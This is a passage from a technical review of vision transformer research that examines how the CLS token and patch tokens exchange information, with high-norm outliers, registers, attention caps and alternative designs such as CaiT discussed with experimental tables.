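If every patch gives CLS a weight of at least $\varepsilon$, the weights on patches sum to at most $1-\varepsilon$. The largest difference can then grow by at most a factor of $2-\varepsilon$ per layer, while CLS grows by a factor of 2. The largest difference relative to the length of CLS, $\rho_\ell=\max_i\|e_i^\ell\|/\|x_0^\ell\|$, therefore satisfies

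$$\rho_{\ell+1}\le\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho_\ell.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound shrinks by 5% per layer. After ten layers it is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of its original size. With enough layers, every patch token would point in the same direction as CLS.

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that CLS never changes direction. The proof would also work for a patch of sky that attended only to itself, if every other patch attended to it. In a real ViT, CLS also attends to the patches, so its direction can change. Lappe and Giese found that CLS in DINOv2-L doesn't resemble its final state until the last layer, so patches that became more like CLS in the middle layers would not necessarily resemble the model's final image representation. The proposition also applies to all patches alike. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't explain why only some become outliers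 or why their norms rise so sharply.

### The order of events in DINOv2-L

Ma and colleagues followed groups of patches from 100 VOC 2007 images through a trained DINOv2-L. They defined outliers by attention instead of norm, as patches that contained only background but received more attention from CLS in the last layer than any patch containing part of an object.

These patches began to attend unusually strongly to CLS around layer 13, and their average attention weight on it peaked at 0.40 in layer 15. Their norms rose sharply around layers 17 and 18. Between about layers 18 and 20, CLS began to attend to them much more strongly than to other patches. These changes occurred in the same order in DINOv2-g and OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, but were weaker in OpenCLIP.

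Ma and colleagues selected the outliers by what happened in the last layer, so this sequence shows that patches which ended up as outliers had read CLS strongly, but not how often patches that read CLS strongly become outliers. Selecting patches by how strongly they read CLS in layer 15 and then following them through later layers would measure that.

Ma and colleagues also don't report how much the outliers received from CLS at layer 15. They may have received little, because Fesser and colleagues found that CLS is the main attention sink in the early layers of all three models, before patch tokens take over this role in deeper layers.

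### Capping how strongly patches read CLS

An intervention gives stronger evidence than the order of events. Ma and colleagues limited the weight that any patch could give CLS to a cap $\Omega$ in every layer and distributed the excess among the patches:

$$\tilde A_{i0}=\min(A_{i0},\Omega),\qquad \tilde A_{ij}=A_{ij}\,\frac{1-\min(A_{i0},\Omega)}{1-A_{i0}}\quad(j\ge1).$$

For example, suppose a patch gives CLS a weight of 0.4 and one of its neighbours 0.3. With a cap of 0.1, CLS gets 0.1 and the neighbour's weight rises to 0.45. The cap doesn't directly change how CLS reads the patches. In DINOv2-L, it had these effects:

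| Cap | Outlier norm | Ordinary background norm | CLS attention to outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 54 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 53 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 0.115 |

The attention column gives the total weight on all outliers in the last layer, and the norms are from the layer before. Both fell steadily as the cap became stricter, so how much patches attend to CLS affects how outliers develop.

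The effect varied greatly between models. In DINOv2-g, a cap of 0 lowered the outlier norm from 478 to 53, barely above the ordinary background norm of 50. In OpenCLIP-L, it lowered the outlier norm only from 109 to 89, while the ordinary background norm stayed near 24. Blocking CLS removed about 99% of the outliers' excess norm over ordinary background in DINOv2-g, 84% in DINOv2-L and 22% in OpenCLIP-L.

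The groups of patches stayed fixed, so other patches could have become outliers under the cap without appearing in the outlier column. The average norms of object and background patches also fell, so a large-scale shift of outliers to other patches is unlikely. Because patches were selected for their extreme attention, almost any disturbance might have reduced that attention somewhat. A control that capped attention to some other token would show the size of this effect.

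The reason the cap works is less clear. It blocks what patches receive from CLS, but it also makes them attend more to one another. If CLS mainly served as a place where some heads could direct attention with little effect, the cap may have lowered the norms by disrupting those heads. One could separate these effects by keeping the attention weights unchanged and replacing what patches receive from CLS with its average over many images. If the outliers still formed, image-specific information from CLS would not be the cause.

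Ma and colleagues measured norms and attention in the capped model but did not train probes on it, so we also don't know whether the former outliers still hold global information. In Vilas and colleagues' ViT-B/32, patches represented the class just as well when they could not attend to CLS. Blocking CLS might therefore remove the large norms but leave much of the global information in place.

### How the two explanations fit together

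In DINOv2-L, patches read CLS most strongly in layer 15, and the MLP that creates the large norms is in layer 17. These look like successive steps of one process. Information from CLS could activate the register neurons, which then write the large values that attract attention from CLS in later layers. Jiang and colleagues set the neurons' activations directly, so their intervention works regardless of what normally triggers them.

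Neither study tested the link between the two steps. One could apply the cap and record the register neurons' activations in layer 17. If the activations fell along with the norms, and restoring them under the cap brought the large norms back, that would be good evidence that reading CLS affects the norms through these neurons. If the neurons stayed active while the norms fell, reading CLS would have to affect the norms in some other way.

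Even in a single chain, CLS can't be the only trigger for large norms. With a cap of 0 in every layer, no patch can receive anything from CLS, either directly or through another patch. Yet the outliers in DINOv2-L had norms two and a half times those of ordinary background tokens, and those in OpenCLIP-L nearly four times. The remaining excess must come from the patches themselves, perhaps because the register neurons also respond to plain, repetitive content or to certain positions. Input from CLS therefore seems to be a major cause of large norms in the two DINOv2 models and a minor one in OpenCLIP.

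### Repairing trained models

Ma and colleagues used the same idea to repair trained models in three ways. One of them, masking, applies a cap of 0 when the model runs. The other two combine masking with changes to the model, because training with unrestricted access to CLS may have affected the weights.

Their "surgery" changes the value vectors that patches supply to other tokens. For each head in certain layers (13 to 16 in DINOv2-L), the researchers used 500 ImageNet images to find up to three directions that repeatedly made large contributions to the value vector of CLS. With these directions as the columns of $D$, they changed each patch's value vector $z_i$ to

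$$\tilde z_i=z_i-\alpha D\,[D^\top z_i]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ sets negative numbers to zero. For a single direction, $\alpha=1$ would remove the component that points along it. The researchers used 2.0 for DINOv2-L, 3.8 for DINOv2-g and 7.0 for OpenCLIP, which reverses the component instead of merely removing it. Surgery therefore does more than clean out information from CLS, and its success is only indirect evidence about the cause.

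Fine-tuning adjusts the whole image encoder and penalises the kurtosis of the attention weights that patches give CLS, which is high when a few weights are far from the rest. For DINOv2-L, a second term keeps the final CLS vector close to the original model's, while OpenCLIP continues its usual training on images and captions.

The table compares these repairs with registers. "Objects" is the percentage of VOC 2007 images in which TokenCut, another method for finding objects from patch features, correctly located an object. "Attention" is the mIoU of object masks made from CLS attention on ImageNet images. "Text" is the mIoU on VOC 2012 when OpenCLIP's patches are matched to class names.

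| | Objects, DINOv2-L | Objects, DINOv2-g | Attention, DINOv2-L | Attention, DINOv2-g | Text, OpenCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 60.1 | 52.4 | 55.2 | 47.4 | 33.4 |
| Trained registers | 65.6 | 64.8 | 52.0 | 61.4 | – |
| Test-time register | 64.6 | 62.2 | 64.6 | 50.5 | 35.1 |
| Masking | 61.7 | 62.1 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 40.5 |
| Surgery | 66.3 | 65.3 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 43.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.7 | – | 64.8 | – | 45.1 |

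All three repairs beat the unmodified models, and the best of them did at least as well as registers in every column. Some of the leads are under a point. For TokenCut, the researchers chose the best of 26 settings separately for each method and dataset, which probably inflates all the scores in the first two columns somewhat.

The OpenCLIP results are the most informative about the mechanism. Masking raised the score by seven points but barely reduced the outliers' norms. A test-time register, which is meant to move the large norms out of the image, raised the score by less than two points. Reading CLS may therefore reduce the local content of many ordinary patches, as well as the few that become outliers.

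Ma and colleagues don't report classification accuracy for any repaired model, so we don't know how much the repairs reduce it. The loss could be substantial, since OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 lost nearly 16 points when Jiang and colleagues silenced its register neurons without providing a substitute. Masking removes almost all of the excess norm in DINOv2-g, and that model may depend on its outliers in a similar way. The fine-tuning of DINOv2-L discourages changes to CLS, but we can't infer from this how much accuracy remains. Ma and colleagues expect that restricting access to CLS throughout training would work better than repairing a model afterwards, but they haven't tested it. Marouani and colleagues take a related approach by training models that process CLS and patches partly separately.

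### Losing local content without large norms

Patch tokens can also become less local in models without such outliers. *DINOv3* (2025) describes training a seven-billion-parameter ViT with register tokens. Patch norms stayed stable, but the patch tokens gradually became more similar to CLS. Classification kept improving, while segmentation got worse after about 200,000 training steps and eventually fell below its early level.

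The remedy in *DINOv3*, Gram anchoring, leaves the individual patch vectors free to change but preserves how similar they are to one another. If the rows of $X_S$ are the current model's patch vectors, scaled to length 1, and those of $X_G$ come from an earlier checkpoint, the additional loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Gram}}=\left\|X_SX_S^\top-X_GX_G^\top\right\|_F^2.$$

This raised segmentation on ADE20K from 50.3% to 53.6% mIoU, and to 55.7% when the earlier checkpoint processed the images at twice the resolution. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 88.0%. Patches could be drifting towards CLS because they keep absorbing information from it, but *DINOv3* doesn't test this.

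The training objective can also reduce local content. DINOv2 and DINOv3 use iBOT, which hides some patches from the model and trains it to predict another network's representations of those patches rather than their pixels. Baxevanakis and colleagues credit iBOT for the unusually good local information in DINOv2's patch tokens, but the models they compared also differed in other ways. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained DINO models of four sizes with and without iBOT and kept the other settings the same.

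One test used linear probes to recover six kinds of information about each patch's appearance, including its average colour, edges and texture. Another checked whether patch tokens from a crop matched the correct region of the full image. In the two smaller models, iBOT made this matching considerably worse but had little effect on the probe results. In the two larger models, matching stayed as good or improved, while all six kinds of appearance information became harder to decode from the last layer.

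"Local content" therefore covers at least two properties that can change separately, and Gram anchoring also affected them separately. When Weng and colleagues anchored models trained with iBOT to a model trained without iBOT, matching improved substantially in ViT-B. In ViT-L, appearance became easier to decode from the deep layers, but matching did not consistently improve.

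## Which patches the CLS token reads, and designs that separate local from global

A prediction depends on what CLS reads from the patches, which can themselves lose local content by reading CLS. Ma and colleagues measured where CLS attends in the last layer of DINOv2-L on 100 photographs. Patches containing part of an object received a total attention weight of 0.415. Patches containing only background received 0.507, and more than half of that background weight went to outliers.

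Capping how strongly patches read CLS reduced the outliers' share but did little to direct CLS towards the object. With a cap of 0, the weight rose by only 0.035 on object patches, compared with 0.080 on ordinary background patches.

### The lazy aggregation account

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, propose that ViTs summarise images through the background because this is the easiest way to satisfy the training objective. They call this lazy aggregation. Background patches outnumber object patches in most photographs, and training on whole-image labels rewards a correct summary without indicating where the object is. Since every patch can attend to every other, the model can spread evidence about the object into many background tokens and build the summary from those.

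Their main measure is the cosine similarity between each final patch token and the final CLS token. The Point-in-Box score is the share of images in which the most similar patch lies inside the box around the object. For ResNets, which have no CLS token, they use the average of the final features instead.

| Point-in-Box (%) | Trained with labels | DINO | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 68.4 | 71.1 | 53.9 |
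| ViT | 42.7 | 44.5 | 39.8 |
| ViT with registers | 41.5 | – | 37.6 |
| ViT with Shi and colleagues' remedy | 55.1 | 69.7 | 50.1 |

Large norms can't explain the low scores. The original DINO has no high-norm outliers and still scores 44.5%, and registers removed the large norms in the other two ViTs without raising their scores. The timing also differs, since the score of a ViT-B/16 trained with labels stayed between about 42% and 44% throughout training, whereas DINOv2's outliers appeared only after the first third of training.

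However, a patch's similarity to CLS doesn't show that CLS reads it. A background token could resemble CLS because it has read CLS, or because both have read the same object patches. The scores should also be compared with chance. If the boxes covered 40% of the image on average, choosing patches at random would score 40%.

Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the input image. Masking up to 70% of the patches, starting with those most similar to CLS, did not reduce the ViT-B/16's accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking the least similar patches first reduced it by up to 60%. The model therefore doesn't need the pixels in the patches most similar to CLS, which rules out the simplest reading of lazy aggregation, that the model recognises objects by their backgrounds. It may still need the tokens at those positions, because a masked patch still has a token that can collect information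 from the object. One could test this by leaving the image intact and stopping CLS from attending to those tokens.

Two training experiments tested the proposed causes. Enlarging the patches from 16 to 28 pixels reduced the proportion of background tokens by about 10% and raised Point-in-Box from 44% to 52%, but accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. It also cut the number of tokens from 196 to 64, so the smaller share of background tokens is only one possible reason for these changes. In a ViT-Small, restricting attention to small windows in every layer raised Point-in-Box from 50.1% to 59.8% and lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. Long-range attention evidently contributes to the effect. But limiting it would help patch tokens keep their local content whatever causes them to lose it, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model is taking a shortcut.

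### Choosing patches for the summary

The remedy, LazyStrike, replaces the usual CLS output with a selective average of the final patch tokens. Let $x_{ij}$ be coordinate $j$ of patch $i$. A filter smooths each patch's vector along its coordinates, which gives $\hat x_{ij}$, and each value gets a stability score:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{\hat x_{ij}}{|\hat x_{ij}-x_{ij}|+\varepsilon},\qquad g_j=\frac1K\sum_{i\in \mathrm{Top}_K(S_{\cdot j})}x_{ij}.$$

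For each coordinate $j$, the model averages only the $K$ highest-scoring patches, and the resulting vector $g$ represents the image. If two patches each have the value 2.0 and smoothing changes one to 1.9 and the other to 1.0, their scores are about 19 and 1, so the first ranks higher.

Shi and colleagues argue that object patches vary less from one coordinate to the next than background patches do. But in an ordinary ViT, the order of the coordinates is arbitrary. Reordering them consistently in all the weights would change which patches the filter favors but not the network's output. A model trained with the filter can learn a useful order, so the method can work even if the argument for it is weak.

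The researchers trained OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 models with different ways of forming the image vector. The segmentation columns give the mIoU from matching patch tokens to class names.

| | ImageNet accuracy | VOC segmentation | COCO segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 55.8% | 10.7% | 3.3% |
| Maximum of each coordinate | 53.1% | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| LazyStrike, $K=1$ | 53.5% | 72.7% | 13.5% |
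| LazyStrike, $K=49$ | 55.8% | 75.8% | 18.5% |
| LazyStrike, $K=98$ | 56.2% | 75.9% | 18.0% |
| LazyStrike, $K=196$ (all patches) | 55.3% | 13.5% | 4.8% |

Taking the maximum of each coordinate across patches, with no filter, achieves 61 of the 65 points gained on VOC and a little over half of the gain on COCO. The benefit depends mostly on letting only some patches contribute to each coordinate, and nearly all of it disappears when all 196 contribute. A plausible reason is that averaging every patch rewards the model for making background tokens resemble the object, and selecting patches removes much of that reward.

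Selection also helped a ViT-B/32 trained with labels, which divides each image into 49 patches. With $K=7$, it located an object correctly in 32.1% of VOC 2007 images, compared with 15.8% when it averaged all patches. Accuracy was nearly the same (64.8% against 64.9%).

The gains extended to larger models and other tasks. In CLIP ViT-L/14, VOC segmentation rose from 17.1% to 72.4%, but on the harder ADE20K dataset it rose only from 1.6% to 8.4%. A detector built on a frozen ViT-B/16 improved from 17.5% to 33.3% average precision on COCO categories absent from its training labels. In the supervised ViT, LazyStrike also removed the large norms. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the large norms are a late symptom of lazy aggregation.

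### When CLS reads registers instead

CLS can also read from registers. Lappe and Giese question what they call the patch integration assumption, that the final image vector is a weighted average of local patch features. Interpretations of attention maps usually rely on this assumption.

They split what the last attention block writes into CLS in four sizes of DINOv2 with registers:

$$o=\sum_{i\in\text{patches}}a_iv_i+\sum_{j\in\text{registers}}a_jv_j,$$

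where $a$ is the attention weight and $v$ the value vector. In the small and base models, CLS attended mainly to patches. In the large and giant models, it attended more to registers, and in the giant model the balance varied greatly between images.

Since attention alone doesn't measure contribution, Lappe and Giese also computed each sum separately, by setting the attention to the other group to zero. They then compared the result with the full output using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

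$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}.$$

Each row of $X$ and $Y$ describes one image, with the average over images subtracted. CKA is 1 if both representations give the same pattern of similarities between images. For the small and base models, the patch part matched the full output almost perfectly. The match was much worse in the large model and worse still in the giant model, where the register part matched the full output better than the patch part did.

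In the paper's most striking example, an image with a clean attention map in the giant model, the patch part and the full output had a cosine similarity of −0.0092, so they were nearly perpendicular. This number is weak evidence on its own, because registers could produce a low cosine by adding the same large vector to every image. Suppose patches contribute $(1,0)$ for cats and $(-1,0)$ for dogs, while registers contribute $(0,10)$ for every image. For a cat, the cosine between the patch part and the total is only 0.1, yet the patches supply everything that separates cats from dogs. CKA would be 1 because it ignores the constant register contribution. The low CKA values are therefore better evidence that registers supply image-specific information in the larger models.

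The same problem affects another of their tests, in which they trained a classifier on the full output, using one image per class, and applied it to the patch part alone. The classifier did poorly in the two larger models, but removing a constant that was present during training could also cause errors.

The highest-norm register in the giant model is nearly identical across images by cosine similarity, which averages 0.9989, but Lappe and Giese show that a few very large coordinates dominate this figure. Layer normalisation shrinks those coordinates before attention, so registers can still pass smaller, image-specific differences to CLS.

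Replacing the registers' content tests whether the model needs it. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, did this after every layer of small and base models. Setting the registers to zero lowered the small DINOv2's classification accuracy from 67.3% to 48.4%. Giving each image another image's registers resulted in 67.8%, and using average registers resulted in 67.0%. DINOv3 and the base models showed the same pattern. These models need something register-like to attend to, but apparently don't need the registers to carry information about the particular image.

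This agrees with Lappe and Giese, who also found that small and base models rely on patches. Parodi and colleagues did not test the large and giant models, where the two studies could conflict. If the giant model bases its predictions on registers, swapping registers between images should change those predictions. If accuracy did not drop, the image-specific information in registers would be redundant.

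### The CLS token as its own register

Removing the registers doesn't necessarily restore the link between CLS and the patches. Like a register, CLS starts without image content and can collect information in every layer. This information stays in its residual stream without attention, so no attention map shows it. Lappe and Giese found that CLS in the giant DINOv2 is nearly complete before the last layer, so the last layer's attention map shows only where a small correction comes from, even without registers.

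Patches may also use CLS as a register. When Parodi and colleagues set CLS to zero after every layer of a small DINOv2 without registers, segmentation with the patch tokens fell from 70.8% to 33.7%. In the version with registers, it fell by only 0.7 points. The difference suggests registers take over a function that CLS otherwise performs for the patches. The 37-point drop probably exaggerates how much the patches depend on CLS, since zeroing registers also exaggerated their importance.

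### Reading a clean attention map

Suppose a giant DINOv2 model with registers classifies a photograph of a dog in a lake. CLS gives 80% of its attention to registers and 20% to patches, with nearly all of the patch attention on the dog. A map that shows only the patches, rescaled to full brightness, suggests that the model used the dog and not the water. But the registers may have collected information about the water many layers earlier. So although registers remove the bright spots from the map, the remaining patch attention may not explain the output.

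An attention map should therefore come with the share of attention that goes to registers and to CLS itself. It would be even more informative to recompute the output from the patch part alone and check whether this preserves the similarities between images. Lappe and Giese's results suggest that it would in small and base DINOv2 models. Even then, the map covers only one layer and doesn't show where the patch tokens got their information.

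Applying the final classifier to individual patch tokens, another common way to obtain explanations, has a similar limitation. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) tests this on DINOv2 and reports that models can be explainable or unexplainable by this method whether or not they have registers.

### Separate weights for CLS and patches

The CLS token has to summarise the image while patch tokens have to describe its parts, so using the same weights for both may be part of the problem. Marouani and colleagues found that ordinary ViTs already separate the two token types. In DINOv2 and the supervised DeiT-III, the layer normalisation before attention sharply reduced the similarity between CLS and patch tokens, while patches stayed similar to one another. The normalisation applies the same learned scales to every token, but CLS and patch tokens have their largest values in different coordinates.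 Shrinking one coordinate can therefore change the patches a lot and CLS hardly at all.

The design makes this separation explicit by giving the CLS token and the patches separate normalisation weights in every layer, and separate query, key and value projections in the first third of the network. They still attend to each other as usual. The model has 8% more parameters but needs no extra computation, since each token still passes through one set of weights.

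They tested the parts of the design in a DINOv2 ViT-L with learned attention biases, which prevent large norms. The segmentation scores are averages over ADE20K, Cityscapes and VOC.

| Separate weights for | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.4% | 64.5% |
| Normalisation | 85.1% | 65.6% |
| Early projections | 85.4% | 64.7% |
| Normalisation and early projections | 85.2% | 66.6% |

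More separation was not always better. Using separate MLPs in the first third of the network as well as separate normalisation gave 65.2%, slightly below separate normalisation alone. Separating all the weights in only the second half of the network gave 64.5%, no better than the standard model.

The full design also helped models with registers, raising ADE20K from 45.6% to 47.5% without changing classification accuracy, so registers and attention biases don't remove everything that limits patch tokens. The gains were less consistent at other model sizes. ViT-B improved by only 0.2 points on ADE20K, and ViT-H improved by 1.1 points but got slightly worse at object detection.

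In DeiT-III, the design helped ViT-B but not ViT-L, where segmentation peaked midway through training and then fell sharply. Marouani and colleagues attribute the decline to the lack of a training loss for patches. Their explanation resembles Shi and colleagues' point about image-level labels and suggests that separate weights can't make up for an objective that doesn't reward local content.

### Adding CLS only at the end

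CaiT, which Touvron and colleagues introduced in 2021, separates the two jobs more completely. The patches first go through all the ordinary layers without CLS. CLS is then added for two "class-attention" layers, where it reads the patch tokens but they no longer change, so the patches never read CLS.

A DeiT-Small with 12 ordinary layers and two class-attention layers reached 80.8% on ImageNet, compared with 79.9% for the standard 12-layer model. A version with 12 layers in total reached 80.3%, the same as a model that averages its patches. The design also helps interpretation, because the attention maps from two layers cover everything CLS reads from patches. In the examples shown, the first layer focused on the object and the second more on its surroundings. The maps can't show what the patches had exchanged before CLS was added.

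CaiT comes close to what Lappe and Giese recommend, which is a model without registers or a CLS token in its hidden layers. The DINOv2 ViT-L that Marouani and colleagues trained with a late CLS token, which was less accurate on ImageNet than the standard model, used this design. Its segmentation scores (mIoU) show what happened to the patch tokens:

| | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K | Cityscapes | VOC |
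|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.3% | 45.7% | 64.2% | 82.1% |
| CaiT | 84.0% | 43.5% | 63.7% | 80.8% |
| Separate weights | 85.3% | 47.3% | 66.6% | 83.7% |
| Standard, with attention biases | 85.4% | 46.2% | 65.2% | 82.2% |
| CaiT, with attention biases | 85.2% | 45.3% | 65.7% | 82.0% |
| Separate weights, with attention biases | 85.2% | 48.4% | 67.4% | 84.0% |

Without attention biases, CaiT had the worst segmentation scores, and with them it beat the standard design only on Cityscapes. This is evidence against the idea that patches lose local content mainly by reading CLS, because if that were true, CaiT should have had the best patch tokens. The biases also improved CaiT's segmentation more than the standard model's, so CaiT's low scores may have been partly because its attention heads had nothing harmless to attend to.

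This doesn't contradict the finding that blocking patches from reading CLS improves trained models. Blocking that route may help a model that has learned to send global information through CLS, while a model trained without the route can learn to spread the same information from patch to patch. CaiT also changes how the training signal reaches the patches, which could by itself lower segmentation scores.

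It is also unclear why separate weights improve segmentation. Patches can still attend to CLS in that design, and separate projections change the information they receive from it, CLS's queries, and how easily the model trains. Any of these changes could explain the gains, and Marouani and colleagues did not test whether background patches held less global information with separate weights.

Probing CaiT's background patches would be a more direct test. If the probes could identify an object elsewhere in the image, that information would have to come from other patches, because CaiT adds the CLS token only after the patch tokens stop changing.
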